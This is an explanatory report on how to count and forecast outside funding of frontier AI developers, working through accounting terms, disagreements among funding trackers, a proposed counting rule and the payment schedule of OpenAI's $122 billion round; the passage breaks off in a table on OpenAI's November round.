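# Estimating and Forecasting Private Investment in Frontier AI, and What It Implies for Competitive Pressure

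## What frontier AI developers are and how they are funded

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Leading AI companies*, the research institute Epoch AI attributes the world's most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs".

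Building and running the models usually costs more than customers pay for them. Developers cover the difference with external finance, which is equity or debt raised from outside the company. The amounts have grown very fast. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* identified nearly $100 billion of equity and debt raised by all the frontier companies it followed. Six months later, OpenAI alone closed a round with $122 billion promised by investors, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*.

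Company accounts, press reports and arithmetic help a great deal in estimating how much more money will be invested in frontier AI. It is harder to tell whether that money makes developers hurry, because companies don't report competitive pressure, meaning the expected loss to a developer from releasing later, or testing longer, than its rivals. More money could reduce this pressure by giving a developer enough cash to wait, or increase it if the developer has promised its investors rapid growth and may feel that it can't wait. Public statements don't settle the question either. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* carried a Reuters report in September 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities, and that Anthropic had released a new model the week before.

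### The developers and their owners

OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies whose main business is AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and is still private, so its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (Gulf News, 2026) lists Microsoft, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the chipmaker Nvidia and Amazon among its main backers. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon also sell OpenAI chips or computing capacity. In 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but its executives now suggest it will list in 2027.

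Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began in 2021 as a breakaway from OpenAI. Its founders worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, but public shareholders do not control the company. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the vote, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion. Hindustan Times's *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes how they also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, resell Claude to their own cloud customers and build competing models.

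The other large American developers are part of bigger listed companies. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, and its funding comes from the budget of Google's parent, Alphabet, rather than from funding rounds. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved its AI work into a unit called Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In October 2026, Meta (2026) reported the launch of Muse Wonder, which Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model". Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, raised money as a separate company until February 2026, when it merged with his rocket and satellite business SpaceX, as Nairametrics notes in *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). SpaceX listed in June. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports that SpaceX's AI unit earns most of its money by renting data-center capacity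 to other companies, including its rivals Anthropic and Google, and that AI accounted for $16.4 billion of the $19.6 billion SpaceX invested in the third quarter.

An AI developer with a rich parent company can still need external finance. Alphabet's businesses generated $42.3 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, while the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. It more than covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and issuing $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

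Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six of China's most notable AI developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. Alibaba and ByteDance are big internet companies that develop models alongside their other businesses. MiniMax and Z.ai specialize in AI and went public in January 2026. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is private and plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. DeepSeek is also private and took no outside money until 2026. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that investors had to join a partnership managed by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, without voting rights and with their money locked in for five years. Only China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and received voting rights. Epoch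 AI estimates that the AI revenue of the six leading Chinese companies is about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

### What the money pays for

Most of the money pays for compute, the computing power that developers use to develop, train and run models. Compute comes from specialised chips, housed by the tens of thousands in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, in *The finances of AI*, estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes $38 billion to build and equip, and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. Nearly all of the cost therefore comes before the data center starts operating. Many developers avoid this upfront cost by renting chips from cloud companies. Renting spreads the cost over smaller payments, but the cloud companies want long contracts in return. Anthropic, for example, must make many of its payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

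Developers use compute for research and development (R&D) and for serving customers. Researchers use R&D compute to test many designs on a small scale, then to train the chosen one on enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the billions of numbers that make up the model. The single large computation that produces the released model is called the final training run. Every answer a model gives customers also takes compute, so the amount needed to serve them grows with use.

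Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three developers for which figures exist. R&D compute made up about 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 45% of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half. Compute for serving customers made up another 28% at Anthropic, but only 12% at MiniMax and 3% at Z.ai, which had much lower sales. Staff accounted for 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from listing documents and are fairly solid. Anthropic's percentages are rough because they rest on press reports of a year-end projection that put total expenses at $9.7 billion, and the company has since reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion for that year.

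Developers must raise much of this money before the revenue arrives, because a model can be sold only after someone has ordered the chips and built the data center, researchers have run their experiments, and the model has been trained and tested. By then the developer is already paying for the next model. Anthropic had expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025 and revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites the broadcaster CNBC. Its costs were thus roughly twice its revenue, even before counting the shares it gave its staff. Such losses are not inevitable. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, but returned to a loss in the third.

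Developers that buy compute ahead of demand risk overestimating how fast demand will grow. Amodei has said that if he buys capacity for tenfold yearly growth and gets fivefold growth, "then you go bankrupt". Zuckerberg is taking the same kind of risk but sounds calmer. He told analysts in October 2025 that if very capable AI took longer than hoped, Meta would use the spare compute in its core business and slow its building for a while, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *Meta Forecasts Bigger Capital Costs Next Year*. A standalone developer has no advertising business that could use its idle chips, which is one reason the same spending can be riskier for Anthropic or OpenAI than for Meta or Google.

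### From a funding round to spending

Developers raise outside money mainly by selling equity or taking on debt. In an equity round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors, who then own part of the company. It doesn't have to repay them. A company that takes on debt must repay the loan with interest. Some instruments fall in between, such as the convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Press reports also cover secondary sales, in which employees or early investors sell shares they already own. Epoch AI points out that the company receives no money from these sales.

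The price of the new shares implies a value for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is that value before the new money comes in, and the post-money valuation adds the new money. In its March 2026 round, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, for a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

Larch is a hypothetical small developer that begins January with no cash, debt or product. It sells new shares for $2 billion at a post-money valuation of $10 billion, so the buyers own a fifth of it. It also borrows $1 billion at 8% interest, which costs $80 million a year. Larch now has $3 billion in the bank.

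It immediately pays $1.5 billion for chips and a modest data center, which is capital expenditure, or spending on assets that last for years. Spread evenly over the following twelve months, it spends $900 million on rented compute for experiments and training and $400 million on staff. Its model goes on sale in October, and from then until December it also spends $200 million on compute to serve its users. Customers pay $50 million in October, $75 million in November and $100 million in December.

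Larch's revenue for the year was $225 million. Its revenue run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, is twelve times its December revenue of $100 million, or $1.2 billion. Both figures are correct, but the run rate is more than five times the annual revenue because Larch grew quickly during the year. Any fast-growing company will show a similar difference. OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025, but by March 2026 it was taking in about $2 billion a month, a run rate of $24 billion. Run rates are also hard to compare between companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only the share it receives, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

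Larch's loss also differs from its spending, because accountants spread the $1.5 billion of capital expenditure over the life of the equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, they charge $300 million a year, and Larch reports a loss of about $1.66 billion before tax, even though its bank balance has fallen by almost $2.86 billion. The fall in cash is a better measure than the loss of how much money a developer needs.

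### Stocks and flows

Some of Larch's figures describe a moment and others describe a stretch of time. Economists call an amount that exists on a given date a stock, and an amount that moves during a period a flow. (This sense of "stock" has nothing to do with shares.)

| Larch's figures | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Post-money valuation, January | $10 billion | Stock |
| Equity and debt raised in the year | $3 billion | Flow |
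| Capital expenditure in the year | $1.5 billion | Flow |
| Other spending in the year, with interest | $1.58 billion | Flow |
| Revenue in the year | $225 million | Flow |
| Revenue run rate, December | $1.2 billion a year | Flow, scaled up from one month |
| Debt owed, end of December | $1 billion | Stock |
| Cash held, end of December | $145 million | Stock |

Larch is valued at $10 billion, but it will run out of cash in late February if its revenue and spending stay at December's level.

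News reports constantly mix the two kinds of figure, and valuations cause the most confusion because they are the largest numbers. OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion in March 2026 to $1.25 trillion in November, an increase of almost $400 billion, but the November round raised only about $15 billion. The rest of the increase is a change in what investors think the existing shares are worth. OpenAI can't spend it on chips, although a higher valuation does let the company raise the same amount of money by selling a smaller share of itself.

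Cash balances can also mislead, because subtracting the cash a company holds from the money it has raised leaves out spending covered by customers' payments. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion between its founding and June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The blogger Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic "has spent very little money". This is right about net spending, which was about $9.4 billion, but wrong about gross spending. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 alone was almost $9 billion, and customers' payments covered much of what it spent.

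At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.8 billion and had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal, which cites the company's listing documents. Some of these contracts run for as long as twenty years, and $69.8 billion of the total is due within twelve months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion equals about $68 billion a year. At that pace, sales would roughly match the payments due within twelve months, and the company would have to meet its other costs from cash, further growth or new investors.

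## Deciding which money to count

"AI investment" can mean any of four quantities. Equity raised is the money developers receive for new shares. External finance is that equity plus whatever they borrow. Total spending is the cash developers pay for equipment, computing, staff and everything else, wherever the cash came from. Spending on training models is the part that buys R&D compute. It covers experiments as well as final training runs, but excludes staff and the cost of serving customers.

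The hypothetical developer Larch has a different figure for each.

| Quantity | Larch's first year | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equity raised | $2 billion | How much will investors stake on the developer's future? |
| External finance | $3 billion | How much can the developer spend beyond what customers pay? |
| Total spending | $3.08 billion | How big is the operation, and how fast does it use cash? |
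| Spending on training models | At least $900 million | How much goes into making better models? |

Larch's $900 million training figure is a minimum because it covers only rented compute. If Larch also ran experiments on the chips it bought, someone estimating its training costs would have to decide how much of that $1.5 billion purchase to include.

Adding these quantities together would count the same money twice. Equity is part of external finance, and training is part of total spending. External finance and total spending are also largely the same money, counted first when it is raised and again when it is spent. Larch, for example, raised $3 billion in January and had spent nearly all of it by December. Adding up totals for several companies can also count money twice. If Alphabet borrowed $1 billion and bought new Anthropic shares with it, each company would have raised $1 billion,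 but only $1 billion would have come from outside the two companies.

In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX, whose accounts include xAI, received $8.3 billion from selling shares and $22.7 billion from borrowing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It also repaid $18.3 billion of debt, largely by replacing old loans to xAI and the social network X with a cheaper one, so borrowing added only $4.4 billion of new money. Counting the full $31 billion received from shares and borrowing would therefore overstate how much new external finance SpaceX raised.

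SpaceX's AI unit had costs of $3.3 billion in the same quarter, including $2.4 billion for R&D. Neither figure measures spending on training alone, because the R&D costs include researchers' pay and the total includes $1.5 billion of depreciation and amortization, which spread the cost of assets acquired earlier over several years. Adding equipment purchases to these costs would count the same chips twice, once when SpaceX buys them and again as they depreciate.

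### Drawing the boundaries

"Private investment" can mean money from investors other than governments, or money put into companies not listed on a stock exchange. Data firms that track funding rounds generally use the second meaning. CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1 2026* (2026) excludes rounds by listed companies but counts money from state investors. It lists MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, among the investors in OpenAI's 2026 round, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, among the investors in Anthropic.

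An estimate of how much a developer can spend doesn't need to exclude sovereign funds, since OpenAI can buy the same chips with MGX's money as with anyone else's. Money from other companies can be counted for the same reason, and there is a lot of it. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) puts corporate venture investment at $149.1 billion in the second quarter, about two-thirds of all venture investment in that period. Researchers have good reason to exclude sovereign funds when they study how much money markets would supply without governments, or how much influence governments are buying. This is hard to do, because published lists of investors usually don't show how much each one paid.

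Leaving out money raised on a stock market is a bad choice for forecasting frontier AI, although it keeps a series comparable with older venture data, which helps in measuring the health of the venture industry. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, more than Anthropic raised in the quarter's largest venture round. Yet SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026), which reports figures from the data firm Crunchbase, treats the listing as an "exit" (a chance for early investors to sell) rather than as funding. Anthropic went public too, in November 2026, The Tech Portal reported. A count limited to unlisted companies could therefore show funding for frontier AI collapsing in 2027 even if investors supplied more than ever.

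A parent company's budget for its own AI division, such as Alphabet's for Google DeepMind, belongs in an estimate of the parent's spending, not of external finance, because the parent has either earned the money or already raised it. Trackers sometimes mix the two. For example, CB Insights names Alphabet among the investors in a $16 billion round for Waymo, Alphabet's own robotaxi company, so some of Waymo's "venture funding" came from its parent.

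xAI crossed this boundary on 2 February 2026, when it became part of SpaceX. James (2026), in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*, gives the price as $250 billion. SpaceX paid by exchanging shares, however, so the deal itself gave xAI no $250 billion to spend.

The estimate should also exclude secondary sales, because they bring the company no cash. These sales are common. CB Insights counted 134 in the first quarter, and about a third of the 100 most valuable private companies have held one. They are still useful evidence of how much investors want the shares, and they may help a developer keep its staff.

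### Why the published totals differ

Three firms published totals for worldwide funding of AI companies in the first quarter of 2026. CB Insights counted just over $226 billion, according to the April issue of its *AIming high* (2026). Crunchbase counted about $242 billion, as reported in BeInCrypto's *AI Absorbs $242 Billion in Q1 Venture Funding*, and PitchBook counted $255.5 billion, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*.

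The biggest difference traceable to a single deal comes from xAI's January round. DFJ Growth's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* repeats the company's announcement that it "raised $20 billion", without dividing the sum into equity and debt. Crunchbase counts the full $20 billion, while CB Insights counts $7.5 billion because its rules exclude loans even when they are part of an equity round. CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026) describes the deal as a "$20B Series E ($7.5B in equity)".

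SpaceX's accounts fit the smaller figure better. The whole group, including its rocket business, took in $8.3 billion from share sales that quarter, so xAI can't have received $20 billion of equity in that time. This doesn't quite prove that the equity was $7.5 billion, because some investors may have paid before the new year.

Adding the other $12.5 billion to CB Insights' total gives about $238.5 billion, within $4 billion of Crunchbase's. The close match in April was partly luck, because by the July issue of *AIming high* (2026), CB Insights had raised its first-quarter figure to $237.6 billion. The same correction now gives about $250 billion, $8 billion more than Crunchbase's original count. xAI explains a large part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from deals that one firm found and the other missed, or that only one of them classed as AI.

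That classification matters most for PitchBook's higher total. About $58.5 billion of it went to companies outside "horizontal platforms", PitchBook's category for general-purpose AI technology. If PitchBook also counts xAI at $20 billion, debt accounts for $12.5 billion of the gap between its total and CB Insights' April figure, and about $17 billion must come from other differences in coverage. Whether a robotaxi company or a maker of military drones is an AI company has no correct answer, but a forecaster of frontier funding doesn't need to decide, because neither is a frontier developer.

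Some estimates appear to disagree only because they cover different regions. The figure in PYMNTS's *AI Startups Raised $221 Billion in Q1* is Crunchbase's count for North America, though the headline looks like a fourth worldwide estimate. The $412.7 billion of first-half venture funding in SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) covers only the United States.

Totals also depend on whether deals are counted when they are announced or when they close. The data firm GlobalData counts deals when companies announce them, and its American total had reached $208 billion by the end of February, according to Mondo Visione's *US VC Funding Value Surges Past $200 Billion In First Two Months* (2026). CB Insights aims to count only what has closed, but its entry for OpenAI seems to mix two dates. The entry gives a date of 27 February and a valuation of $840 billion, but its amount of $122 billion is what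 OpenAI had raised when the round closed in March at a valuation of $852 billion. The $840 billion valuation probably comes from an earlier, smaller version of the deal, since it equals the pre-money valuation of $730 billion plus a round of $110 billion.

The same entry departs more seriously from CB Insights' written rules, which exclude money that depends on future milestones and count each instalment only in the quarter when investors pay it. CB Insights entered the full $122 billion, although some of it was due in later instalments. A tracker's published method is a good guide to its total, but large deals need checking individually.

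The disagreement almost disappears for the frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together announced $172 billion in the first quarter, or $159.5 billion excluding xAI's non-equity financing. The $12.5 billion difference comes from one deal. It is therefore safer to build an estimate from named companies than to start with a tracker's total for "AI" and try to remove everything else.

### The first half, and two misleading numbers

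Crunchbase counted $510 billion in venture funding of all kinds in the first half of 2026. S&P Global counted $463 billion, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI, xAI, Project Prometheus Fuel $463 Billion Venture Funding Surge*, and KPMG counted $560 billion.

Part of the gap between Crunchbase and S&P comes from the number of deals. S&P counted 7,874 rounds backed by venture capital or private equity firms, while Crunchbase counted roughly 11,000 companies that received funding over the two quarters. At the median size of $4 million that CB Insights reports for early 2026, another 3,000 deals would account for only about $12 billion of the $47 billion gap.

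Late reporting could account for the rest, since the two firms may have counted at different stages of disclosure. S&P Global's *H1 2025 venture capital funding up 25% globally* (2025) put the first half of 2025 at $189.9 billion and warned that later disclosures can change the totals. A year later, S&P's figure for the same period was $213.6 billion, about 12% higher. A similar revision would lift S&P's 2026 figure to about $521 billion, slightly above Crunchbase's.

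OpenAI raised $122 billion in the half-year and Anthropic raised $95 billion ($30 billion plus $65 billion). Their combined $217 billion is 43% of the $510 billion in venture funding that Crunchbase counted worldwide. The share is 47% with S&P's total and 39% with KPMG's. Any of these would be an extraordinary concentration of venture money in two companies, but none measures their share of investment in frontier AI, because the totals leave out what Google and Meta spend and what SpaceX raised on the stock market.

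CB Insights also reports a figure of 43%, but that is the share of first-quarter venture funding that went to OpenAI alone.

The $217 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic is even easier to misread. James, using S&P data, reports that all generative AI companies raised $217.7 billion in the first half. The two sources must count differently, because otherwise the rest of the industry would have raised less than $1 billion, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone raised about $7.5 billion in the second quarter.

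The quarterly figures suggest that the near-identical totals are a coincidence. James puts the second quarter at about $70 billion, which leaves roughly $148 billion for the first. OpenAI and Anthropic announced $152 billion between them in that quarter, so S&P must have counted less than the full amount of at least one round, or put part of it in another period. In the second quarter, Anthropic's $65 billion leaves about $5 billion for the other 17 deals. That is less than DeepSeek's round alone, so S&P probably dated or classified that round differently. CB Insights' total for all AI companies in 2025 is also $217 billion.

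### A counting rule

A forecast of frontier funding needs a rule that two people could apply separately and get the same answer. This one is designed to measure how much outside money developers have to spend:

1. Name the developers before counting, and keep the same list for every period in the forecast.
2. Count new shares and new loans, whoever buys the shares or lends the money. Include sovereign funds, corporate investors and stock market listings. Leave out customers' payments, sales of existing shares, shares exchanged in a merger, and loans that replace old ones.
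3. Keep equity and debt in separate columns. Enter a convertible note as equity when the lender provides the money, and do not enter it again when it turns into shares.
4. Enter each round once, on the date it closes, at the full amount that investors have committed. Record the amount they have paid in another column.
5. If a developer belongs to a larger company, estimate its spending instead. Note the parent's fundraising on a separate line and don't add it to the total. If a developer changes hands, switch methods on the day of the merger.
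6. Use company filings first, then company announcements, then trackers. Fix the figures 90 days after the period ends, and publish later corrections separately.

The 90-day cutoff is arbitrary, but some cutoff is necessary because trackers keep revising their totals. Entering each round only once also matters. CB Insights lists Anthropic's $65 billion round as three deals of $50 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion, so someone who combined its list with Anthropic's announcement could easily count $15 billion twice.

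The rule gives the following result for the funding rounds of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the first half of 2026, assuming that the non-equity part of xAI's round was new debt.

| Developer | Equity committed | Debt within the round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $122 billion | None counted |
| Anthropic | $95 billion | None counted |
| xAI, until 2 February | $7.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Total | $224.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

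SpaceX's $75 billion listing goes on a separate line because SpaceX can spend that money on rockets and satellites as well as AI. The $237 billion in the table leaves out loans that the developers arranged outside these rounds and includes money that OpenAI's investors had promised but not yet paid.

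## Working out how much of an announced round has been paid

Under the counting rule, each round counts at the full amount investors have committed, and a separate column shows what they have paid. The amount paid is harder to find. In very large rounds, investors often pay in instalments, called tranches, and some pay only if the company meets a condition. A private company such as OpenAI doesn't have to publish when each payment arrives, but many of its biggest investors are listed companies, whose reports to shareholders include large payments they make.

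This procedure works for most large rounds:

1. Find the company's own statement and check whether it describes the money as received or only as committed.
2. List the investors and their amounts. Put whatever the named amounts don't explain on a line for other investors.
3. Look for each investor's own filings, and use them to separate money paid from money promised.
4. Give every tranche two dates: when the investor paid or planned to pay, and when the public learned of it.
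5. Write down any conditions, including who can waive them and when the promise lapses.
6. Remove sales of existing shares, and credit lines that the company hasn't drawn on.
7. Grade your confidence in each tranche separately.

Epoch AI's database of AI companies is a good model for the records. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the database codes funding rounds. A round has the status "early discussions" while negotiations are tentative, "late discussions" once the company and its investors have settled on an amount and a valuation, and "closed" once the deal is complete. The database's treatment of equity, debt, convertible notes and secondary sales matches the counting rule.

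Each round also has a confidence grade. "Confident" means an official source gives a specific figure. "Likely" covers credible secondhand reports, such as news stories based on insider accounts, and "uncertain" covers weaker evidence. Epoch's revenue table also records whether a figure came from the company or from the media. Its funding table has no such column, but one is worth adding.

Epoch's example of a funding record, the last stage of OpenAI's 2025 round, shows why tranches need their own entries. It lists $20 billion of equity with the status "late discussions", so anyone adding up the equity column must filter by status first. Its notes quote a press report that $10 billion would arrive immediately and $30 billion by the end of the year, with SoftBank providing 75% of the total. That implied SoftBank payments of $7.5 billion and then $22.5 billion. According to TechInformed, SoftBank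 paid those amounts on schedule, in April and on 26 December 2025. Most of the money therefore came almost nine months after it was promised.

### OpenAI's $122 billion round

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed its round with $122 billion "in committed capital". Committed capital can include money that investors have not yet paid, so this figure doesn't show how much OpenAI had received. The post-money valuation doesn't show it either, because it includes the full $122 billion whether or not investors had paid.

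Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. The other investors therefore account for $12 billion, including more than $3 billion from individuals who invested through their banks. OpenAI also mentioned a credit line of about $4.7 billion, which adds nothing to the total because OpenAI hadn't borrowed any of it.

Amazon announced in a press release that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that listed American companies file after major events, gives more detail. Amazon had to pay the $15 billion on 31 March. It could buy the other $35 billion of shares at any time, in whole or in part, but had to buy them all if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. The agreement would lapse at the end of 2028.

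The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, a republished Bloomberg report, identifies the milestone as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. This may be right, but GeekWire found that Amazon had blacked out the milestone's definition in the published contract. The AGI condition should therefore have a lower confidence grade than the listing condition, which Amazon disclosed.

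Amazon still owed the whole $35 billion at the end of March, according to the quarterly report quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, citing Amazon's filing of 31 July, reports that the company paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon didn't explain why it had paid.

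The split suggests that Amazon chose to make at least the second-quarter payment. Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares within five business days of OpenAI reaching the milestone, according to GeekWire, but it bought less than half of them that quarter. The milestone could explain both payments only if OpenAI reached it in the last days of June and the purchases fell on either side of the quarter's end. Either way, an analyst who counted none of the conditional money until OpenAI listed would have missed $35 billion.

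SoftBank's payments are easier to follow. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three tranches of $10 billion each, for 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. The company's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms the April payment, and its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms the July one. SoftBank borrowed the money for both, but the estimate counts it only once, as equity investment in OpenAI.

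SoftBank gives its dates in Japan time, and every payment falls on the first day of a quarter. For most of 1 April in Tokyo, it is still 31 March in San Francisco, so a database could put the first $10 billion in either quarter. The simplest solution is to always use the investor's date.

The timing of Nvidia's payment is the hardest of the three to establish. On 25 February, two days before OpenAI announced the investment, Nvidia was still "finalizing" it and warned that the deal might not go through, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia's quarterly reports combine OpenAI with its other investments, but they still put some limits on how much Nvidia could have paid by the end of each quarter.

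Nvidia put a total of $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the three months to 26 April (Nvidia, 2026), so it can't have paid OpenAI the full $30 billion by then. It had $27 billion of investment commitments outstanding, which it expected to pay by the end of its financial year in January 2027. If that figure includes everything Nvidia still owed OpenAI, Nvidia had already paid OpenAI at least $3 billion. Three months later, Nvidia (2026) reported $25 billion of outstanding equity commitments, which raises the minimum to $5 billion on the same assumption.

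The table lists the whole $122 billion by the date on which investors paid or expected to pay.

| Date | Investor | Amount | Evidence | Confirmed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | Amazon | $15 billion | Amazon's filings | $15 billion |
| 1 April | SoftBank | $10 billion | SoftBank's announcement of payment | $25 billion |
| April to June | Amazon | $13.7 billion | Amazon's July filing | $38.7 billion |
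| 1 July | SoftBank | $10 billion | SoftBank's announcement of payment | $48.7 billion |
| July | Amazon | $21.3 billion | Amazon's July filing | $70 billion |
| 1 October | SoftBank | $10 billion | SoftBank's schedule | |
| By January 2027 | Nvidia | $30 billion | Nvidia's forecast for all its commitments; at least $5 billion probably paid by July | |
| No date given | Other investors | $12 billion | OpenAI's total minus the three large promises | |

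The first five rows get the grade "confident". SoftBank's October tranche is "likely", since the company had paid on schedule in 2025 and for the first two tranches of 2026. The $12 billion is also "likely", because financial investors without special terms usually pay when a round closes. The dates of Nvidia's payments are "uncertain", though its $30 billion promise is well documented.

A database updated on 30 June would have shown only $25 billion as confirmed, although Amazon had by then paid another $13.7 billion. The public learned of that payment a month later. Recording both when a payment was made and when it became public lets a researcher correct the payment history without hiding what forecasters could have known at the time.

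### Did only $37 billion arrive at closing?

SaaStr, a website about the software business, argues that OpenAI received only about $37 billion when the round closed. That total consists of $15 billion from Amazon, a first $10 billion from SoftBank and $12 billion from other investors. It includes nothing from Nvidia because, SaaStr says, Nvidia was paying mostly in computing capacity.

The filings support $25 billion of this sum, if a payment on 1 April counts as arriving at closing. The $12 billion is a reasonable assumption. Nvidia could have paid anything from nothing to $18.6 billion by OpenAI's closing date, since its April accounts don't show whether its payments came before or after that date. The total at closing was therefore between $25 billion and about $56 billion. SaaStr's figure is plausible, but correct only if the smaller investors had paid in full and Nvidia had paid no cash.

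SaaStr cites OpenAI's announcement as evidence that Nvidia was providing computing capacity. But OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists Nvidia's $30 billion as part of the new investment and describes the Nvidia capacity separately, as three gigawatts for serving users and two for training. The sizes don't match either, since five gigawatts of data centers would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) also treats the $30 billion as an equity investment made alongside compute agreements.

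Nvidia's accounts also suggest that it paid for its shares in cash. If it had paid for some in computing capacity, the shares it added would have been worth more than the cash it spent on them. In the six months to 26 July, it added $31 billion of shares in private companies. It also seems to have bought about $12 billion of listed shares, judging by how much those holdings grew after allowing for price gains, sales and companies that went public. The total of about $43 billion is close to the $42.4 billion of cash it spent on shares in the same period. A large payment in computing capacity therefore seems unlikely, although this calculation is rough.

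The disagreement may come from confusing how Nvidia pays with what OpenAI does with the money. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a different plan, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia would have paid in cash, and OpenAI would have spent most of it on using Nvidia's chips, according to Newsio's *Nvidia’s investment in OpenAI will be in cash* (2025). This is called circular financing, because the investor's money returns to it as payment for its own products. OpenAI still receives cash, but it may have less freedom in how to spend it.

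SaaStr also says the $37 billion came without conditions from investors that have no vendor relationship with OpenAI. This can't be right, because $15 billion of it came from Amazon, which sells cloud computing to OpenAI. And SaaStr gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for Amazon's conditions, two years before the deadline in Amazon's filing.

Its label for the other $85 billion, "conditional, deferred, or vendor-linked", covers promises with very different risks. SoftBank's remaining $20 billion had fixed dates, while Amazon's $35 billion depended on events or on Amazon's own choice. By the end of July, OpenAI had received all of Amazon's $35 billion and half of SoftBank's $20 billion. Even if the $37 billion figure was exactly right on 31 March, it was at least $45 billion too low by then.

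### The November round

OpenAI's next round shrank before it closed. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives the original target as at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, gives the target as up to $30 billion. The reports differ on whether $30 billion was OpenAI's minimum or maximum, which is a good reason not to put much weight on a figure from funding talks.

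OpenAI later cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. By 6 November, investors including the fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price had wired about $11 billion. On 12 November, CNBC's sources put the round at $15 billion and the valuation at $1.25 trillion.

A database using Epoch's categories, with an extra column for payments, would have changed as follows.

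| Date of update | Status | Equity | Valuation | Paid | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target fell | Early discussions | About $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | None | Uncertain |
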